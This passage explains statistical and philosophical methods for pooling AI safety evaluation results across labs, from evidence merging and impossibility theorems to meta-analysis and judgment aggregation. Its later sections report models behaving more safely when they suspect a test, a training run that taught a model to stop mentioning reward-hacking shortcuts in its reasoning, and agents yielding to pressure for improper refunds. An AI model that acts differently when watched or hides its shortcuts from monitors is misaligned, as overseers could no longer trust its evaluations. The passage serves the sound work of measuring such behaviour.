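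This caution can leave a group with no informative conclusions. The simplest rule that meets all of Williamson's revised conditions is to accept only what every member accepts, and no informative statement follows from all three labs' evidence bases. Another of Williamson's rules is to accept whatever at least one member accepts and nobody disputes. This restores the conclusion in the original example, but it also gives every member a veto. A developer could dispute each unfavourable result about its own model, and someone would have to decide which objections were reasonable.

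Williamson intends the approach for groups that have a genuine common interest and evidence they can make explicit, such as a drug approval committee, and doesn't claim that it works between opponents. Developers assessing one another's models share a common interest only in part.

### Counting shared evidence once

Williamson's account covers what may enter the merged base, but not what to do when labs hold some of the same evidence. Babic and colleagues developed their evidence-first method for this problem. The group's members agree on a prior and write it as a small number of imaginary observations, such as one success and one failure. They then list their real observations, remove duplicates, and add up the successes and failures. The prior also counts only once, because a group whose members have no evidence knows no more than any one of them.

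In their main example, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether to hire someone who develops television series. Each knows eight of the candidate's past shows:

| | Successes | Failures | Estimated chance of success, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 6 | 2 | 7/10 = 70% |
| Beatrice | 2 | 6 | 3/10 = 30% |
| Both, each show counted once | 8 | 6 | 9/16 = 56% |

The average of their estimates would be 50%. The right answer is higher because the two shows on both lists were failures, and averaging counts them twice.

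Overlap can also change a safety verdict. Labs B and C each saw 5 harmful actions in 400 runs. Suppose both had included the same 200 transcripts from the developer, with 4 harmful actions among them. Adding the two labs' totals gives 10 in 800, and the lower end of the interval is 0.60%, which breaches the 0.5% limit. Counting each run once gives 6 in 600 and a lower end of 0.37%, which does not breach it. If the shared transcripts had contained no harmful actions, the correct count would be 10 in 600, with a lower end of 0.80%, which is still a breach.

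The evidence-first method gives the group a full probability distribution for the rate, so the group has a margin of error as well as an estimate, and knows how much to adjust when new results arrive. The group also gets the same answer whether its members learn something new before or after they combine their evidence, whereas with ordinary averaging the order can change the answer.

Babic and colleagues also point out that a group can rationally be more confident than any of its members. If the heads of marketing, finance and operations each give a company a 97% chance of breaking even, and they rely on largely separate information, the combined figure should be above 97%, whereas averaging them gives only 97%. Agreement doesn't always justify a more extreme number, though. Two labs that each find a harm rate of 10% in 1,000 separate runs should still estimate about 10%. Multiplying their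 odds instead would give about 1%, because that method treats a measured rate like an opinion about a single event.

If the labs can't share their evidence, the method still narrows down the combined rate. Suppose two labs have equally large bodies of evidence and report rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *p*₂ is at least as high as *p*₁. The combined rate lies between *p*₂/(2 − *p*₁) and (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(1 + *p*₂), depending on which evidence they have in common. For Ahmed and Beatrice, the range is 41% to 59%. If two labs both report a harm rate of 1%, the combined rate could be between 0.5% and 2%. It is lowest if they saw the same harmful runs and different harmless ones, and highest if they saw the same harmless runs and different harmful ones. With a limit of 0.5%, that range is too wide to be much help, so the labs should at least disclose which runs they have in common.

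Besides an agreed prior, the method requires observations to be interchangeable, like balls drawn from a single urn, where only their number and colour matter. Test runs from different labs are often less alike than that.

### An impossibility theorem for evidence

Merging evidence has an impossibility theorem of its own. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, considers different kinds of evidence that each rank several hypotheses from best to worst supported, and asks how to combine the rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands. Stegenga proves the same for evidence. With at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses, no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

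- **Unanimity:** if every kind of evidence ranks one hypothesis above another, so does the combined ranking.
- **No dictator:** no single kind of evidence always determines the combined ranking.
- **Independence:** the combined order of two hypotheses depends only on how each kind of evidence orders those two.
- **Ordered output:** the method produces a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.

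A majority vote among the kinds of evidence fails the last condition. The scores in the table below come from a reply by Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*. To give them a subject, suppose that a model deleted a file and investigators want to know why:

| Explanation | Logs | Repeat tests | Readings of the model's internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
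| It was gaming the grader | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| It was sabotaging the task | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Two of the three kinds of evidence favour misreading over gaming, two favour gaming over sabotage, and two favour sabotage over misreading. If the investigators look only at these rankings, then whichever explanation they choose, two of the three kinds of evidence will favour a different one.

One way out is to drop one of the conditions. Stegenga regards the ban on dictators as a requirement of rationality, because relying on one kind of evidence means ignoring the rest. Unanimity has exceptions, as when two doctors each report giving a patient a drug that helps on its own. Either report alone makes survival more likely, but the two drugs together are lethal. Critics of Arrow's theorem most often give up independence, and some real voting systems violate it, such as the Borda count, which gives each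 candidate points according to their place on every ballot.

Stegenga's version of independence also rules out using any information beyond the rankings, and this is the easiest part of the condition to give up. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that takes into account how strongly each kind of evidence supports a hypothesis. If the investigators treat the three kinds as equally reliable and add the scores, gaming the grader comes first with 1.9, ahead of sabotage with 1.3 and misreading with 1.1. If they learn that the internal readings are ten times as reliable as the other two kinds and weight them accordingly, sabotage comes first with 1.03, against about 0.2 for each of the others.

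Stegenga anticipates this objection and replies that scientists often can't calculate such numbers, because there are several equally rational ways to weigh the quality and relevance of evidence. A ranking may be the most they can justify. Lehtinen agrees that the weighing is hard, but argues that investigators always know something about it. Deciding which evidence to include already gives some sources a weight of zero and others more than zero. If even one source provides more than a ranking, throwing away the extra information makes no sense. Investigators who run into a cycle can also re-examine the evidence, which is rarely an option after an election. *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice*, published in *Mind* in 2020, continues the debate.

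Lehtinen's argument seems stronger than Stegenga's for test results. Stegenga accepts that the probability of the evidence is easy to calculate when a hypothesis describes something like draws from an urn, and counts of harmful runs are similar to such draws. Asking whether a model is over or under a limit also involves only two hypotheses, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The difficulty is more serious for questions such as why a model misbehaved, where investigators have to compare logs, experiments and internal readings without a common scale. For those questions, impossibility theorems are no reason to prefer merging evidence to merging verdicts.

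### Independent judgements and shared mistakes

When labs reach separate verdicts, their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas a bug in a single analysis of the merged data can mislead everyone who relies on it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if labs judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three labs is right 78% of the time, and among nine labs 90% of the time.

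Condorcet's condition fails when labs have too little data, as with the labs that had only a 30% chance of detecting a breach. So the choice depends on whether bugs or small samples are the bigger problem. Suppose that three labs test a model that is over the limit, and that any analysis has a 10% chance of containing a bug that hides the harmful actions. If bugs in different analyses are independent, the chances of detecting the breach are:

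| Method | Each lab has 30% power | Each lab has 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three separate verdicts | 18% | 94% |
| One analysis of the pooled data | 63% | 90% |
| Majority of three analyses of the pooled data | 68% | 97% |

When samples are small, pooling the data for a single analysis is far better than combining separate verdicts, even though one bug can ruin that analysis. It is slightly worse when samples are large. In both cases, the labs do best if they pool their data and have several teams analyse it separately. Condorcet's theorem therefore supports independent analysis more than it supports keeping the data apart.

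Independent analysis doesn't help if the data are faulty. Suppose two labs each find 1 harmful action in 400 runs, and a third finds 20 because its grader flags harmless behaviour. The pooled count of 22 in 1,200 is a clear breach, but in a vote the faulty lab would lose two to one. A vote limits how much any one lab can distort the result. But an assessor with the separate counts would notice that the third lab's was far higher than the others and could check its transcripts.

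Separate verdicts are also less independent than they look if the labs use the same public tasks or the same language model as a grader. Babic and colleagues note that even a slight correlation between people quickly reduces the value of adding more of them. If the labs' estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, nine labs provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and no number of labs would provide more than five independent ones would.

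### What testers know but didn't record

Testers may also know things that their records don't show, and their verdicts can reflect this knowledge in a way that a table of scores can't. Someone who watched the runs may have noticed that the simulated network was behaving oddly, or may suspect, from long experience with similar models, that an agent was holding back. An outsider who received only the scores from Zero Energy, for example, might have included the run that AISI excluded and counted it as a failure.

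On Williamson's theory of evidence, people can see something clearly without being able to describe it, and what they see is still part of their evidence. But a group can merge only what its members can communicate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested using the observer's degree of belief in place of whatever they can't put into words, so a tester might report being 80% sure that an agent was holding back. Williamson objects that this gives direct impressions too much authority. Someone who knows they are colour-blind should doubt their first impression that a jacket is green, and a tester who has wrongly suspected several earlier models should be similarly cautious.

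Testers could describe much of what they leave out, but they had no reason to write it down. Labs could attach notes on faults, excluded runs and doubts about the grader, and the group could let them challenge the use of their own results. Collecting each lab's verdict alongside its data would also help. If a lab is much more worried than its results seem to justify, its testers may have seen something that isn't in the logs, and the assessor can ask them what it was.

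## How are test results from different labs pooled?

Before labs can merge their data, they have to find out whether their tests measure the same thing. Adding up the counts is the last step and usually the easiest.

### One format for every result

Batzner and colleagues published their shared format for test results, Every Eval Ever, in June 2026, along with a public collection of more than 200,000 results. Each test run gets its own record:

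| Part of the record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a direct run or from a paper or leaderboard |
| Model | The model's exact name, and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length of a reply, tools and prompt template |
| Results | The score, its possible range, its margin of error, and whether higher or lower is better |
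| Single items (optional) | The prompt, reply, score and tool calls for each task |

It is easy to overlook whether a higher or lower score is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the format marks it as missing instead of filling in a default.

The format doesn't settle conflicts between results. LLaMA 65B's two scores, mentioned earlier, both count as valid records, and a reader can see that different software produced them and decide whether to compare them. If a developer disputes a score, the maintainers attach a note and invite a new submission, but they keep the old record. Such gaps aren't unusual, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article by one of the project's partners, reports differences of up to 20 percentage points between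 nominally identical tests.

Most existing results lack the information that would explain such a gap. In the collection, 98% of rows omit the inference platform (the service that ran the model), although the same model can give different outputs on different services. Developers seem to document their own tests worst. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same model and test. The developers recorded none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside testers recorded 17% of them on average.

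Even when all the settings are recorded, two labs may not have run the same test. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 public tests and compared the scores with the published ones, item by item. On one test, all 1,000 item numbers matched, but none of the questions did. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different questions. Pooling the results by item number would have combined answers to unrelated questions. The researchers caught the mismatch because the format can identify an item by a hash, a short code computed from the question and its reference answer.

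On another test, the published replies of a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. The model had begun each reply with a line break. The software treated the line break as the signal to stop and deleted everything after it. On a test of harmful behaviour, a blank reply would normally count as safe.

### What a score can hide

Problems like Pythia's show up only when someone reads the outputs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers should analyse their logs to check whether the score reflects what the model can do, whether that ability would carry over to real use, and whether the model did anything dangerous during the test.

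They tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a test with 50 tasks in which an agent plays an airline's customer service representative and another model plays the customer. Its usual score is the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times in a row. For each task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose five successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any five runs. An agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs of a task would get 56/252, or 22%, for that task.

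The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially ones where the more capable agents did worse. Language models then read the logs and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, without seeing the official grade. The researchers checked the results by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

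Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents scored under 2% on the flawed half. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are flawed, so the higher figure is reliable only if the manual checks were correct. Another group had already found many of the same faults, which supports those checks.

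Pooling would not have revealed these faults, because every lab that used the original 50 tasks would have shared them. The combined estimate would have been very precise but wrong. If only some of the labs had removed the flawed tasks, their scores would have differed from the other labs' by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to the agents.

The logs also showed differences that the overall score didn't measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An assessor interested in how easily agents give in to pressure should therefore pool the counts of improper concessions rather than the overall scores.

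Counts like these depend on who reads the logs. Kirgis and colleagues advise testers to write an explicit rule for classifying behaviour and check it against human judgements on logs they didn't use to write it. If the question is whether an agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the search mainly needs to avoid missing any. Testers who report a rate for other labs to pool have to account for both missed cases and false alarms.

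Suppose a model does something harmful in exactly 1% of runs. One lab's grader catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so the lab reports a rate of 1.89%. Another lab's grader catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%, so that lab reports 0.70%. Each lab can correct its figure if it knows how often its grader errs:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

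For the first lab, this gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1%, and the second lab's figure is also 1%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the grader's estimated false positive rate can change the result a lot. If the first lab thought its grader flagged 1.5% of harmless runs instead of 1%, it would get 0.44%, which is below the 0.5% limit in the earlier examples. A lab with a noisy grader would do better to have people check every flagged run.

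### Averaging the labs' rates

Once the results are comparable, the simplest way to combine them is a fixed-effect average, which assumes that every lab is measuring the same true rate. Each lab reports its estimate *y* and its standard error *s*, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. More precise labs get more weight:

pooled estimate = Σ(*y*/*s*²) / Σ(1/*s*²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(1/*s*²)

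If one lab finds a rate of 10% with a standard error of 1 point and another finds 13% with a standard error of 2 points, the first gets four times the weight. The weighted average is 10.6%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

This formula works badly for rare events. A lab that saw no harmful actions would calculate a standard error of zero and get infinite weight. When labs are estimating a single common rate, they can avoid this problem by adding up their harmful actions and their runs, as in the earlier example of 14 harmful actions in 1,200 runs.

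Both methods can mislead if the labs' true rates differ, as they may when one lab's tasks are more provocative than another's. In one earlier example, two labs each saw 6 harmful actions in 400 runs, while a third saw 20 in 4,000. Chance alone would produce such a large spread only about 1% of the time if all three had the same true rate. A hierarchical model allows for real differences by giving each lab *i* its own rate *pᵢ*:

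log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) = *μ* + *uᵢ*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a harmful action, which keeps the estimated rates between 0% and 100%. *μ* is the centre around which the labs vary, and *uᵢ* is lab *i*'s distance from it. The model treats these distances as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and estimates *μ* and *τ* from the data. Each lab's weight is 1/(*s*² + *τ*²), with *s* on the log-odds scale. If *τ* is zero, the result is again the fixed-effect average. The labs count almost equally when *τ* is large, because even a huge number of runs at one lab provides little information about conditions at the others.

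For the three labs, a standard shortcut for estimating *τ* gives 0.65, so a typical lab's odds are about 1.9 times higher or lower than the central value:

| Method | Weight of the largest lab | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts | 83% | 0.67% | 0.46% to 0.94% |
| Hierarchical model | 39% | 0.98% | 0.43% to 2.2% |

Neither result is a breach under the agreed rule, but the hierarchical model makes a dangerous rate far more plausible. It also predicts that a fourth lab that tested the AI model with its own tasks could have a true rate between about 0.2% and 4%. It moves the existing labs' estimates closer together, from 1.5% to 1.3% for the small labs and from 0.50% to 0.54% for the large one.

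Three labs are too few to estimate *τ* well, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The model also measures the size of the disagreement but doesn't identify its cause. If a faulty grader caused the small labs' higher rates, the right response would be to fix the grader, because averaging its errors with good data would hide the problem.

The same approach can include separate terms for tasks, graders and models. Kirgis and colleagues recommend it for large samples of logs and point to HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues' 2025 framework for such statistical models. None of this makes a difference for the original Labs A, B and C, because their rates are so close that the estimate of *τ* is zero.

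### Labs that used different tests

An average makes no sense if one lab used easy tests and another used hard ones. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. In a common version, the probability that model *m* succeeds at task *j* is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*aⱼ*(*θₘ* − *bⱼ*)))

Here *θₘ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the task's difficulty, and *aⱼ* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

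This lets labs combine results from different tests as long as some models took more than one of them. Suppose *a* is 1 for every task. Lab 1 gives test X to an old model and a middle one, which score 50% and 73%. Lab 2 gives a harder test, Y, to the middle model and a new one, which also score 50% and 73%. On each test, the better model is one unit ahead, because an advantage of one unit raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. The new model is therefore two units ahead of the old one and should score about 88% on test X, which it hasn't taken. If no model had taken both tests, the labs would have no way to put the results on the same scale. Even when a model has taken both, someone has to choose the zero point, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

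The research group Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models that have taken different sets of tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which treats each test as a single item with its own difficulty and slope and so needs only published scores. Working with individual tasks requires item-level results, which are becoming easier to find. OpenEval, a public repository, has more than 8 million replies to 225,000 items from 64 tests, including safety tests such as SafetyBench and Do-Not-Answer.

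Item-response models can also help find broken tasks. If stronger models fail a task more often than weaker ones, the estimate of *aⱼ* is negative. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this pattern in the airline test.

For a safety test, *θ* could stand for a model's tendency to cause harm and *b* for how strong a temptation must be before the model acts harmfully. The weak point is the assumption that one number can describe each model. This may be roughly true of general ability, since models that do well on one hard test often do well on others, but it may not be true of harmful tendencies. A model that cheats on coding tasks may still refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a single "harmfulness" score would then predict neither behaviour well.

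### When summaries are as good as the full data

Labs are often more willing to share summaries than item-level results, so it matters how much information a summary loses. The statisticians Danyu Lin and Donglin Zeng answered this in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data in meta-analysis* (2010). They proved that, in large samples and for all the commonly used statistical models, combining summaries is as precise as analysing all the original data together, under these conditions:

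- The quantity of interest has the same value at every lab.
- Any other unknown quantities in the analysis, such as each lab's baseline rate, are separate for each lab.
- Each lab's summary comes from maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the value under which the observed data would have been most probable.

Each lab's data contribute a curve to a joint analysis. The curve shows the logarithm of the data's probability for each possible value of the quantity, and it peaks at the lab's estimate. With plenty of data, the curve near the peak is almost exactly a parabola. Two numbers describe this parabola. They are the position of its peak, which is the estimate, and its sharpness, which is 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard error. A joint analysis adds the labs' curves, and the sum of the parabolas peaks at the fixed-effect average. Someone who has only the estimates and standard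 errors can therefore closely reconstruct the part of the curve that matters.

When there are few harmful actions, the curve is lopsided and the parabola approximates it poorly. But if the labs share one rate and their runs are independent, the total number of harmful actions and the total number of runs contain all the information in the data about that rate, however small the sample. In the example with three labs of 400 runs each, full transcripts would have added nothing to the calculation, but the labs could have used them to check each other's grading, which the theorem assumes is correct.

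Summaries lose information when the labs have more in common than the quantity they report. Suppose two labs want to know how much a model's safeguards reduce its harm rate. Lab 1 does 900 runs with the safeguards on and 100 with them off, and Lab 2 does the reverse. If each lab reports only the difference between its two rates, both differences are imprecise, because each depends on a group of just 100 runs. If the model's true harm rate in each condition is the same at both labs, an analyst can instead compare all 1,000 runs with safeguards to all 1,000 without. Getting the same precision from the two differences would take nearly three times as many runs.

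The labs could get that benefit by sharing four counts instead of transcripts. But the benefit depends on the labs testing under the same conditions. If Lab 2 uses harder tasks, most of the runs without safeguards will be on hard tasks, and the safeguards will look more effective than they are.

### When the total points the wrong way

Uneven mixtures like this can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that labs test two models, M and N, on easy and hard safety tasks and count the failures:

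| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Model N | 18 of 900 (2%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

M has a lower failure rate than N on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is almost three times N's because 90% of M's runs were on hard tasks, while 90% of N's were on easy ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen if M's results came mostly from a lab that specialises in difficult attacks and N's mostly from its developer's routine checks.

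The solution is to calculate the failure rates separately for each kind of task and then weight them by the same mixture of tasks for both models. With equal shares of easy and hard tasks, M would fail 5.5% of the time and N 8.5%. If 90% of the tasks were easy, the figures would be 1.9% and 3.3%. M fails less often with any mixture, but the size of its lead depends on the mixture the assessor chooses. An item-response model makes a similar correction by estimating how difficult each task is.

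The totals also give a false sense of certainty. If the two models had the same overall rate, a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 3.3% would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Comparing the models within each kind of task points the other way, towards M being safer, but the evidence for that is fairly weak, with a P value of about 9%.

Pooling the raw data prevents this mistake only if someone records the difficulty of the tasks and accounts for it. Labs that share only summaries can avoid the mistake by reporting separate counts for each kind of task. It is harder to avoid when the labs differ in something nobody thought to record, such as how long each lab let its agents run.

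### What more data can't fix

Some errors remain no matter how many results the labs combine. The simplest is counting the same evidence more than once. Batzner and colleagues' software flags likely duplicates but still accepts them, leaving analysts to decide which to remove. More than 70% of the results in the collection come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often repeat scores from earlier ones.

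Labs can also run the same tasks, which limits how much pooling helps. Suppose a lab runs 40 tasks ten times each and finds an average harm rate of 5%, and the tasks' true harm rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error is then about 1.6 points when the 5% is used as an estimate for all tasks of that kind. If ten labs run the same 40 tasks, pooling reduces the standard error only to 1.3 points, because the extra runs give no information about other tasks. If each lab writes its own 40 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

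Labs may also skew the pooled rate by choosing which results to submit. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 1% and many labs each do 400 runs, but each submits its results only if it saw three or fewer harmful actions. About 43% of the labs would submit, and their pooled rate would be 0.55%. Adding more labs would make that figure more precise but no closer to 1%. Labs could guard against this by registering their test plans before running the tests, so that missing results would be noticeable. Reuel and colleagues' reporting format has a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 tests they examined.

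Models that recognise tests create a similar bias even when every lab is honest. In an OpenAI study of six models, reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A model that voices this suspicion doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. But suppose a model causes harm in 0.2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of each lab's evaluation runs and 10% of real ones, the labs will all find a harm rate of 0.56%, while the real rate is 1.82%.

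Logs can also differ because developers train their models differently. This matters most when graders rely on the reasoning a model writes while working out what to do. If training penalises a model for shortcuts it mentions there, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them, even if it still takes them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run, not part of any released model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the pressure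 caused the change. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

These figures show how a pooled comparison could go wrong. One developer's model might be like Google's at the start of that run, and another's like Google's at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the second model would take 126 shortcuts for every 100 the first took on the same tasks. The first would mention about 89 of its 100, and the second about 80 of its 126. A grader who counted only the admitted shortcuts would conclude that the second model was safer.

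Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning on request. Researchers gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are older models, but if newer ones differ as much, a clean transcript is weaker evidence of good behaviour for some models than for others.

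Giving a monitor more of the log doesn't necessarily help it catch violations either. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra's logs and missed 19% of those with a violation when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or give the number of logs. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't freely choose a different monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

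When labs pool results from different developers' models, they should grade what the agents did wherever they can, such as which files they changed or which commands they ran. An admission in an agent's reasoning is still useful evidence that it took a shortcut, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it didn't. How much weaker depends on how the developer trained the model.

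## How can the labs' final verdicts be combined?

An assessor who can't get logs or counts has to work with the verdicts themselves. If the verdicts are simply yes or no, someone has to decide how many labs must report a breach before the group does. Suppose three labs test a model independently, each with 30% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| The group reports a breach if | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real breach |
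|---|---|---|
| All three labs do | 0.01% | 3% |
| At least two labs do | 0.7% | 22% |
| At least one lab does | 14% | 66% |

The best rule depends on how likely a breach is beforehand and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the starting probability of a breach is 50%, letting any lab raise the alarm is better than a majority vote unless a false alarm is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a miss. If the starting probability is only 10%, the any-lab rule is better only when a miss is at least 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

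The assessor can also skip the voting rule and treat each verdict as evidence. A lab is six times as likely to report a breach if there is one as if there isn't (30% against 5%), and about 0.74 times as likely to report none (70% against 95%). If the probability of a breach starts at 10%, it becomes 4% if no lab reports one, 27% if one does, 75% if two do and 96% if all three do. With the 11% threshold from Williamson's table of utilities, one report of a breach is enough to act on, while the 54% threshold requires two. One such report outweighs five verdicts of "no breach", because labs with so little statistical power usually miss a breach.

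Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger consider this kind of Bayesian analysis theoretically optimal, but note that simpler rules need fewer assumptions. To use the Bayesian analysis here, the assessor has to know each lab's power, which depends on how far over the limit the model is.

An alarm from any lab can also trigger a new, larger test instead of serving as the final verdict. If that test has 95% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, the two stages together detect 62% of breaches and raise a false alarm 0.14% of the time. This procedure detects more breaches than the majority vote and raises fewer false alarms, but it requires more testing.

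### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A safety verdict usually rests on several findings, and labs can disagree about those too. Suppose they accept that a model is unsafe if and only if it is capable of a serious attack and its safeguards fail to prevent one:

| | Capable? | Safeguards fail? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Lab 3 | No | Yes | No |
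| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each lab's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces modern interest in it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In their 1986 example, three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty not to do something, whether the defendant did it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

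The labs can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which gives "unsafe", or vote directly on the conclusion, which gives "not unsafe". When a model counts as unsafe exactly if both premises are true, voting on the premises is always at least as likely to give "unsafe", because any majority that considers the model unsafe also accepts both premises.

The reverse is true when either of two findings would be enough. Suppose a model is unsafe if it can help with a biological attack or with a cyberattack. Lab 1 finds only the biological danger, Lab 2 finds only the cyber danger, and Lab 3 finds neither. Two of the three labs call the model unsafe, but if the labs vote on each danger separately, they reject both by two to one.

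This makes the result of premise voting depend on how finely the question is divided. "Safeguards fail" might mean either that users can trick the model or that thieves can copy it. A majority of labs could accept the general statement even though a majority rejects each specific one. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, call this an instability of the premise-based procedure, and it gives power to whoever writes the list of questions.

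Treating the model as unsafe whenever any lab says it is doesn't avoid the problem. If only Labs 2 and 3 had tested the model, one would have found it capable and the other would have found its safeguards broken, but neither would have called it unsafe, so an assessor who looked only at their conclusions would miss the danger.

### Which vote is more accurate?

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures in a simple model where each voter judges each premise independently and has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. In this model, voting on the premises is more likely to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. It requires a majority to be right about each premise, but the two majorities can consist of different voters. Voting on the conclusion requires the same majority to be right about both premises.

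Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove the stronger result that, under similar assumptions, premise voting is more likely to get every question right than any other rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike. Their proof therefore doesn't cover cautious rules, such as treating a safeguard as broken if any lab says it is. They also find that choosing the most popular complete set of answers is often only slightly less reliable than premise voting.

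The labs' reasons for a verdict matter if someone will act on them later. Suppose the labs correctly clear a model but wrongly believe that it is incapable of an attack, when only its safeguards prevent one. The developer might then relax the safeguards.

If only the final verdict matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more accurate than voting on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this happens when there are few voters, they aren't very competent and the conclusion is rarely true. For example, if three labs are right about each premise 60% of the time and each premise is true half the time, voting on the conclusion is right 73% of the time and voting on the premises 71%. But always answering "not unsafe" would be right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a procedure can score well by rarely answering "unsafe".

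It is more useful to count misses and false alarms separately, as Alabert and Farré (2018) do in *The doctrinal paradox*. For labs that are right about each premise 75% of the time, their model gives these results:

| | Real dangers detected, 3 labs | False alarms, 3 labs | Real dangers detected, 11 labs | False alarms, 11 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | 71% | 13% | 93% | 3.3% |
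| Vote on the conclusion | 59% | 9% | 66% | 0.8% |

The false-alarm rates are for the hardest case, in which one premise is true and the other false. Alabert and Farré prove that the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is always higher for premise voting than for voting on the conclusion, for any odd number of voters, three or more. Premise voting also does better if misses count for more than false alarms. If false alarms count for more, the better method depends on how competent the labs are. With three labs and false alarms three times as bad as misses, premise voting is better only if each lab is right about each premise more than 75% of the time. With 11 labs that are each right 75% of the time, premise voting is better until a false alarm is nearly 11 times as bad as a miss.

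They also propose a compromise in which the group accepts the conclusion if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. With 11 labs at 75% accuracy, this rule detects 78% of dangers, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With three or five labs, it gives the same result as voting on the conclusion.

Adding labs can make a vote on the conclusion worse, much as it did when each lab had only 30% power. When a danger is real, so that both premises are true, a lab that is right about each premise 65% of the time accepts both only 42% of the time. As more such labs vote, the majority becomes almost certain to be right about each premise but wrong about the conclusion. To avoid this, labs need to be right about each premise more than 71% of the time when there are two premises, and 87% when there are five.

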